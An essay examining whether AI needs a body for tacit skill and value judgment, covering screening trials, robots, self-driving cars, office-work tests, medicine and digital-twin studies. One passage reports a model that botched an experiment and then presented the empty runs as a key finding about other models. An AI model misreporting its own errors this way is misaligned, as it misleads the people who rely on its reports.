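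Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result. The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If workload means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in eight still had a second reader.

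The improvement in detection is hard to interpret. In these percentages, a cancer counts as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings or within two years. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and about 5.0 without it. So AI helped find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

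Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case treatment would not have helped the patient. Live Science reports that the additional detections included more cancers with the potential to progress. Deciding whether to treat a slow-growing tumour is judgment in the economists' sense, and a risk score does not measure how much a particular woman would mind an unnecessary operation.

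At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial shows that software can do much of the second reader's work, but not that it can screen women by itself. Defenders of the claim could add that reading an image never required much use of the body. Polanyi also discussed how doctors tap on a patient's chest and interpret the sound together with what they feel in their fingers, a skill that does require a body and that no one could learn from an archive of photographs.

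### The bread machine

*The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), by the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi, describes the best-known attempt to build a manual skill into a machine. In 1985, the Japanese company Matsushita was designing a home bread maker, but its loaves had an overcooked crust and an underdone middle. The engineers compared X-rays of machine-kneaded dough with X-rays of a baker's dough, without success. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, then trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel famous for its bread and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After about a year of trial and error, she and the engineers reproduced the effect with special ribs inside the machine.

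Ribeiro and Collins (2007) objected in *The Bread-Making Machine* that the machine does only part of a baker's work. It copies the movements of kneading, but its owner still measures the ingredients, decides what sort of loaf suits the occasion and notices when something has gone wrong. A baker can adjust to damp flour or a cold kitchen, whereas the machine relies on its owner to follow the instructions.

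This is a good reason to ask how much of a task people have arranged around any machine that seems to have mastered it. But it does not show that the rest of the baker's work requires a human body. Choosing a loaf for a funeral requires knowledge of customs, and noticing that dough is too wet may require only a sensor.

The story gives defenders of the claim some support, because Tanaka had to learn with her own hands before the engineers knew what to build. The question is whether a machine can now learn from the baker without someone like her in between.

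### How robots learn

Robots can learn a movement from demonstrations that nobody has analysed. Typically, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the next movements from the latest images. Polanyi observed that studying a skill's separate motions is not enough, because the learner must also discover how to coordinate them, and the network must learn this coordination too.

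Small mistakes can put the robot in positions that the demonstrator was never in, where the network has few training examples to draw on. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 17-step task only about 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷). Developers therefore also record people recovering from mistakes or correcting the robot while it works.

The other main method is trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*. A program scores each attempt and adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Because real robots are slow and break, much of the practice usually takes place in simulation. Developers vary details such as weight and friction so that the skill still works on a real robot.

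Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2025) applied learning from demonstration to surgery in *SRT-H*. One network processed the camera images and produced short instructions in words, and another turned the instructions into movements. The robot performed a 17-step part of a gallbladder removal, which involves clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders and corrected its own mistakes, but it was slower than an expert surgeon. Eight successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The organs also came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing.

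Table tennis leaves much less time to recover from a mistake. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a robot largely in simulation and then had it play people it had never faced. It won 13 of 29 matches, beating all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. It had trouble with very fast or low balls and with judging spin. These are failures of bodily skill, but they could come from the robot's sensors, motors or training, so they do not show that it needed human muscles.

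In *π0.5*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) tested whether a robot's skill transfers to new surroundings. It trained the robot on data from many homes, other robots and the web, then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The robot often succeeded, but it sometimes could not open drawers with unfamiliar handles. Its arm could also block its view of a spill it was meant to wipe up, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. A small child would probably do better with the drawer, which suggests that people learn more general manual skills from experience than this robot did from its data.

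These robots are evidence against the view that manual skill requires a human or living body, but they do not refute the view that it requires a body of some kind, since they all have one. They learn from recordings of movement, which may supply the information that language models lack when they rate how people move.

### Driving in traffic

Driving combines bodily skill with social conventions. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Levy and Murnane used it as an example of work that would be hard for computers to take over. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to so many things that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules behind the driver's behavior. Six years later, Google announced that it was testing self-driving cars on public roads.

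Levy and Murnane may have been right about the rules, but engineers got around the problem partly by training networks on recorded traffic to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injuries from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where drivers face the difficult left turn.

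This is strong evidence that a machine can perform an everyday tacit skill safely without a human body. But the comparison does not cover everything a driver can do. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff can suggest what a car should do in ambiguous situations. As with the bread machine, people have arranged part of the task to suit what the machine does well.

The cars have also failed in ways that human drivers find strange. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses stopped for children. Collins might have expected trouble in situations like these, where a driver has to understand what other people are doing. But the school bus rule is in the driver's handbook, so the cars broke a rule that people can easily put into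 words.

### Office work without a body

A missing body should matter least when people do the work on a screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models can do its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short reports, building data tools, researching data centres and planning studies. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, one attempt at each task and no human help.

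The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but did not allow them enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer's was clean and simple.

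*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

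No model passed any task, partly because Epoch had already removed one, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first try. Still, the models did worst where the work was open-ended. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar pattern in a test of earlier models, the best of which fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from combining several sources. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the newer model's remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. When it is hard to describe what a model lacks, the missing skill is probably at least partly tacit.

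A model that lacks the skill would not necessarily gain it from having a body. The best argument that it might comes from Dreyfus, who thought people notice what is relevant because they have needs. A researcher who would be embarrassed to publish a silly result has a reason to ask why 22% of the runs came back empty, while a model has nothing comparable at stake.

A shortage of examples or feedback is a simpler explanation. A developer can train a model to write code by checking automatically whether the code works, but there is no such check for whether a finding is important. Published reports show which findings their authors chose, but seldom which ones they rejected or why. New employees also get months of comments from colleagues, whereas the models had one attempt.

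The scores fit these explanations better. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, although neither model had a body. OpenAI's best result did not improve, so newer models do not always do better, but differences in training can evidently have a large effect. Having a body was also not enough to meet the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Two models matched the contractor on the data centre task but fell short of that standard, so the contractor must have too.

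### The patient who looked at the floor

Medicine often requires the doctor and patient to be in the same room. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls an appointment from when she was a medical student. She had questioned a woman with abdominal pain and concluded that it was probably irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the woman the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the floor. He said gently that she seemed worried. The woman told him that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and that she was afraid she had it too.

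Afterwards, the supervisor told Chida that a doctor learns how to look, and that "when you care, you get a feel for it". Chida, who now runs a training programme for doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital, argues that AI cannot get this feel. AI can process the information people give it, but it "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist".

The supervisor was using a kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi described. People recognise moods in a face but cannot say exactly which signs they rely on. But Chida also had a body and working eyes, and she missed the sign. The supervisor had more experience and had known the patient for a long time. Perhaps he also cared more, though Chida's shame afterwards suggests she cared a good deal.

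A camera could record that the woman was looking down. Cameras or microphones could also pick up Chida's other examples of careful observation: a pause before an answer, pits in a fingernail and a change in heart sounds between visits. The quality of the recording would matter. Polanyi tells how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, but recognised him in a film of him walking. A system would also need many recorded appointments, with some account of what each patient turned out to be worried about, and privacy would make those hard to collect.

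Chida is right that a program that only reads finished X-rays cannot choose what to examine, but one that holds a conversation can, because its questions determine what it learns. Tu and colleagues (2025) tested such a program in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Actors playing patients described their symptoms by text message to either the program or a primary care doctor. The program diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and both the actors and specialist doctors rated it higher on most measures, including empathy. But the primary care doctors were not used to working by text, and neither they nor the program could see the actors' eyes.

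In *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026) also count reading nonverbal cues as tacit knowledge, and they doubt that AI can master the tacit side of medicine. They think a trainee must be at the bedside with a teacher to learn it. Yet they want training systems to combine video, speech and trainees' bodily signals such as heart rate, and they expect such systems to capture details of communication that even experienced teachers might miss. They can imagine robots with a surgeon's hands and eyes, but not with the courage they think a doctor needs.

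After the supervisor noticed the woman's fear, her doctors still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely cause, but they spent the next 15 minutes talking about her sister, her fears and what her own cancer screening should involve. The supervisor had seen that something was wrong and asked her about it. He learned what mattered to her, which is part of judging what an outcome would be worth to her. A machine might be able to notice and ask, but the woman also had to be willing to answer, and she was talking to a doctor she had known for years.

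## Can models predict what people value and choose?

The woman who feared cancer could explain what mattered to her once someone asked. Often nobody can ask, because the patient is unconscious or the product does not exist yet, and somebody has to predict what people would want. A model that predicts this is attempting judgment in the economists' sense, which makes these predictions the most direct test of the claim.

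A prediction can be about a group or about an individual. Suppose 60 of 100 commuters will carry an umbrella tomorrow. A model that picks 60 names at random gets the group total right, but to be right about individuals it has to predict that Ana will carry hers and Ben will not. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that shuffling a model's predictions among people leaves them just as accurate about the group but removes any information they held about each person.

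### Centaur

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes the broadest attempt to predict human choices, a model of the same name built from Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of Llama's own, to predict what each person did next. They scored the model only on the human choices, so training did not reward it for completing the instructions.

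The researchers held back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur. For each choice, the model took the person's earlier actions in the experiment as input and assigned a probability to every possible next move. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training data. One replaced the spaceship story used in training with a story about magic carpets, and another had three slot machines, a number that did not occur in training. A third used logic problems, which were absent from the training data.

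They reported the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The table shows these scores converted back into typical (geometric mean) probabilities, so higher is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
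| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none tested |

Centaur beat the researchers' specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments that had such a model. It also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

These predictions are about individuals, but they are limited. Centaur is given a person's earlier moves in the same game, which is like predicting whether Ana will carry an umbrella on Friday after watching her from Monday to Thursday. The test does not show that Centaur could use her umbrella habits to predict whether she would want a biopsy. Many of the experiments also use points as rewards, so, like the Iowa gambling task, they reveal little about how much people value an outcome.

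### What Centaur's critics object to

Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well but object to calling it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. A proper theory also rules some results out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to fit such data as easily as real data. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in tests by Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues.

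In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. On four tasks, they replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have stopped predicting human choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did. It seems to rely partly on patterns in the sequence of responses, such as how often people repeat a choice. It did better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

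In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices without a person to follow. Their criticism matters more to anyone who wants a machine to choose on a person's behalf. A program that always predicts Ana will do what she did yesterday may be right on most mornings about whether she takes an umbrella, but left to itself it would keep choosing the umbrella after the rainy season ended. In one of their tests, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur had predicted people's choices in this game well, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched machines. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and playing.

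The evidence on this point conflicts. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone and reported that it explored its options in one game much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not in the same game. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) somewhat supports the more favourable view. In that study, Centaur stood in for human participants while AI agents developed theories of choice, and some of those theories also held for real people.

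Centaur can predict choices without the missing mechanisms, but their absence makes it less trustworthy when conditions change, as when a new weather app corrects Ana's reading of the forecasts.

### Simulated shoppers

Companies often want to know only what a group will prefer. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can replace a consumer panel. It used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans in total had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. Two of the researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive.

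For each real participant, a model played a consumer with similar characteristics, such as age and income, and was given the same product description. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models nearly always chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore asked for a short written answer instead. A program compared each answer with reference statements for the five ratings and converted it into a probability for each rating. With this method, GPT-4o's ratings had nearly the same distribution as people's, scoring 0.88 on an index where 1 means identical. Its ranking of the products reached 90% of what Maier and colleagues call human test-retest reliability.

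The researchers calculated this score without repeating any surveys. They split each panel at random into two halves, measured how well the halves agreed on which products were more appealing, and divided the model's agreement with one half by that figure. A score of 90% is further from perfect than it sounds, because each half-panel has sampling error. A model that predicted the true average appeal of every product perfectly would score above 100%. If the two halves correlated at 0.7, for example, such a model would correlate at √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with either half and score about 120%.

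The result is still good for a model with no training on these surveys. A conventional machine learning program trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the rest. But the researchers adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they expect the method to fail for products that people have seldom discussed online.

A model can match a group's overall ratings while poorly predicting which products the group prefers. In one check, the researchers gave Google's Gemini no information about the consumers. Its overall distribution of ratings came even closer to the human one, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. It now gave uniformly high ratings, as the human panels had.

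Each person rated a single product, so the study could not test whether a model can predict what Ana in particular would buy. People also often say they will buy things and then don't. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) instead compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records. The simulated shoppers are models that select products from pictures of supermarket shelves. In tests on 11 public datasets, the mix of product categories on their receipts differed from real households' later purchases by 0.017 to 0.018 on a measure of divergence, while the households' own mix drifted by 0.012 over time. The simulated shoppers also responded to price changes about as strongly as shoppers do in field studies. Lee developed the software, and for these tests it could use each household's usual products, so much of the match may come from people buying the same things again. Still, the results suggest that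 models' success in predicting group behavior extends from survey answers to actual purchases.

### Digital twins of individual people

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers questions as one particular person, using a long record of what that person has said. The startup Simile recently raised $100 million to develop the idea. The company grew out of a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each. Their models reproduced the participants' answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

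Larger tests have been much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) started from a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, thinking and economic preferences. They invited these people to join 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to their digital twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an answer of 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

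| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model predicted people's answers with 75% accuracy, compared with 63% for answering at random. Giving it hundreds of a person's past answers barely improved accuracy over using their age, income and politics. The past answers did help it rank people relative to one another, but the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, and digital twins built on Centaur did worse.

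The contrast with the 85% result comes mostly from what each study measured. Nearly everyone would rather have a free holiday than a parking fine, and a program that predicts such common preferences will match the pattern of anyone's answers across questions without any information about that person. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and examined how far each person departed from it. In four large datasets, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these departures. Predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model in all four.

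*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in classic experiments on decision-making. In one, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The twins also got the direction of the average effect wrong in four of the 12 experiments. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' predictions of personality scores mostly stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

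Randomness in people's answers explains only part of the twins' low scores. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in people's departures from the average was stable between the two occasions and 39% was noise. The twins captured about 5% of the variation, roughly a tenth of what a perfect predictor could have captured.

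Most of the stable part was specific to the question. One person may like jazz and dislike coriander, and a long questionnaire about their personality would reveal neither. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the twin recovered about 10%. The twins did better at predicting people's support for particular policies, where facts such as party membership are relevant.

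Models are currently useful for predicting what a group will like, but they are poor at predicting how one person differs from the group. For a decision such as Ana's biopsy, her own answer to a similar question last month is a far better guide than a digital twin's prediction.

### What families know about a patient's wishes

To judge whether the twins failed because they lack bodies, we need to know how well people do. Medicine offers a comparison. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers have tested these predictions by questioning patients and relatives separately in advance.

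*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives considered scenarios such as a coma after a stroke. The relatives and other representatives correctly predicted the patient's treatment choice 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* adds that representatives chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. In the dementia studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and in one of those studies earlier discussion did help.

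Even these figures may overstate how well relatives predict what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 patients and their representatives, who considered four decisions about treating a stroke. The representatives were right 76.5% of the time overall, but most patients had wanted the same thing. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how often someone would have been right by always naming the most popular choice.

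| Decision | Representatives | Always naming the most popular choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

In these three cases, people who knew the patient did slightly worse than a stranger who knew only what most patients want. Digital twins failed in much the same way when Ahn and colleagues compared them with the average answer. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* may be referring to this kind of comparison when it describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, although 68% accuracy would be well above chance if patients' wishes were evenly divided.

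Patients themselves are also uncertain. The same article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably over time. Almost none of them had been in a coma, so they too were guessing how much they would value surviving one.

A statistical model could estimate what most patients want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a "patient preference predictor" that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use surveys of large numbers of people about their background, values and treatment wishes to predict what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. Rid and Wendler expected it to do at least as well as relatives for an average person. Others want to train a language model on the patient's own emails, messages and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that this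 could respect individual values and spare relatives some of the stress of guessing.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's writing reveals their wishes, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, and if it does not, the model will produce a plausible answer based on other people. The results for digital twins partly support this objection. But the evidence may be indirect and scattered across 20 years of messages, too many for a family to read in an afternoon. A model that found the relevant messages and showed them to the family would be useful even if it made no predictions.

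*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI or relatives predict patients' wishes better. Without a direct comparison, the studies of relatives show only that having a living body and knowing the patient for years do not guarantee good predictions.

### The objection from Mises and Hayek

Some economists would say that all these studies look for something that does not exist. The Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek developed this argument against central economic planning in the first half of the twentieth century, and defenders of the claim can also apply it to AI.

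In *Human Action* (1949), Mises argued that a person's scale of values appears only in what the person does and has no separate existence. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Only a few people know each fact, and often they could not pass it on to a statistician. They act on what they know, and prices carry the effects to everyone else. If valuations are tacit and arise only when somebody really has to choose, past records do not contain a complete set of them for a model to learn.

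Some evidence fits part of this claim. When office workers chose a snack a week ahead, many changed their minds once it arrived. Patients also change their minds about treatment. People's explanations of their preferences also seem to add little to what their choices reveal. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to compare ways of allocating donor hearts and fitted their choices with a simple weighted sum of goals, such as years of life gained. Language models that were also given people's explanations predicted their other choices no better than the weighted sum did.

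The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that there is nothing to predict beforehand. More than half of the variation between people's answers was stable from one month to the next, which would not happen if people made up their valuations afresh each time. An Austrian economist could fairly reply that people give up nothing when they answer a questionnaire, so their answers are not real choices. But the households in Lee's data spent real money, and the mix of things they bought changed only slightly.

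Mises's definition also makes the objection hard to use against a model that predicts well. If a valuation is only what a person does when choosing, a model that correctly predicts what Ana will do has predicted her valuation. It does not need a complete list of her values, just as a weather forecaster does not need to know the position of every air molecule.

Hayek's point is stronger, because a model cannot use facts that nobody has recorded. But his argument was about human planners, who had bodies and still lacked local information. Sharper senses would not have given it to them. A machine in Ana's kitchen might have more of that information than an official in the capital.

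### Which failures point to the body

Most of the digital twins' known failures have explanations that do not involve the body. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to answers a model would give from demographic facts alone than to the person's own answers. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not, and they expressed more trust in technology. These look like tendencies of the underlying language model that a description of a person is too weak to override.

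*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that twins also reason more deliberately than the people they represent. Developers train chatbots to give careful, well-argued answers, and that alone could produce the difference, though defenders of the claim might attribute it to a lack of gut feeling.

Ahn and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause. They gave a simple statistical method the same records of people's past answers, along with other participants' answers to the new question. In one dataset, it explained 15% of the variation in people's departures from the average, while the language model explained 5%. So the records contained information about individuals that the language model did not extract, although the comparison is uneven because the language model had not seen anyone's answers to the new question. Even 15% is far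 below the stable 61%, which suggests that the records also contained too little information. Further training on people's answers brought the spread of the twins' answers closer to that of real people, but the answers then captured less about how each person differed from the average.

If the twins failed because they lack a body, their largest failures should be in the 39% of variation that changed over four weeks, since hunger, pain and tiredness come and go. Their largest failures were instead in the stable part, which a passing bodily state cannot explain. Some of the variation that changed may well be bodily, and no twin had the data to predict it, but it may equally come from careless clicking, a change of mood or a recent conversation.

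Lasting differences between bodies could explain some of the stable part. For example, whether coriander tastes of soap to someone seems to depend partly on their genes for smell. A model does not need a nose to allow for this, because people can report how coriander tastes to them, and one answer will usually stay accurate for years.

Failures that fit the bodily argument should therefore appear when models predict choices that depend on the chooser's condition at that moment, or reactions to sensations so new that few people have described them. The twin studies mostly asked about attitudes, reasoning and hypothetical decisions, so they tested neither. This makes them equally weak evidence for the claim and against its most plausible form.

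### An experiment with bodily measurements

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding bodily measurements to the record. A few hundred people would come in six times over two months, three times after breakfast and three times after fasting overnight, in random order. At each visit, they would state how much they would pay for a hot meal, a nap or a seat in a warm room, and for things whose value hunger should hardly affect, such as a novel or a donation to a museum. The researchers would then carry out one randomly picked choice so that the answers had real consequences, as Mises would require.

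They would record each person's time since their last meal, blood sugar, heart rate, skin temperature and own hunger rating. They would also repeat some questions within the same visit. If Ana values the meal at £9 and then at £7 ten minutes later, the difference is mostly noise. If she says about £9 throughout one visit and about £3 throughout another, something about her or her situation has changed.

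Suppose 50% of the variation in people's valuations of the meal is stable, 30% changes between visits and 20% changes within a visit. A model with only past records could explain at most about half of the variation. Data on each person's condition could raise the limit to 80%. If only 3% of the variation changed between visits, hidden bodily states would hardly matter for this choice, and the argument would lose much of its practical importance.

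The researchers would then compare several ways of predicting the same choices.

| Predictor | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A language model with a modest record of the person's past choices | The starting point for comparison |
| A statistical model with the same record | Whether the language model is falling back on stereotypes |
| The language model with a much longer record | Whether the data were too thin |
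| The language model with the modest record and that day's bodily measurements | Whether a bodily input was missing |
| The language model with measurements from one of the person's other visits | Whether extra numbers help even when they are wrong |
| Strangers with the modest record and the measurements, some of them hungry and some full | Whether having a body helps |

If that day's measurements improved predictions for the meal but not for the novel, and measurements from another visit did not help, the model had been missing information about the person's body. This alone would not show that the model needed a body of its own. The strangers would also have to outperform the model on the meal using the same information, especially when their own hunger matched the participant's. But a hungry stranger might do worse than the model by assuming that everybody is hungry, as the office workers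 did about their future selves.

In a second stage, the researchers would prepare a drink with an unfamiliar flavour and ask the predictors how much each participant would pay for another glass. Some of the strangers would taste it first, while the model would receive the recipe and a chemical analysis. The researchers would then give the model descriptions from ten people who had tried the drink, then from a hundred. Defenders of the claim should expect the tasters to keep predicting better than the model however many descriptions it receives, while opponents should expect the gap to shrink with more descriptions.
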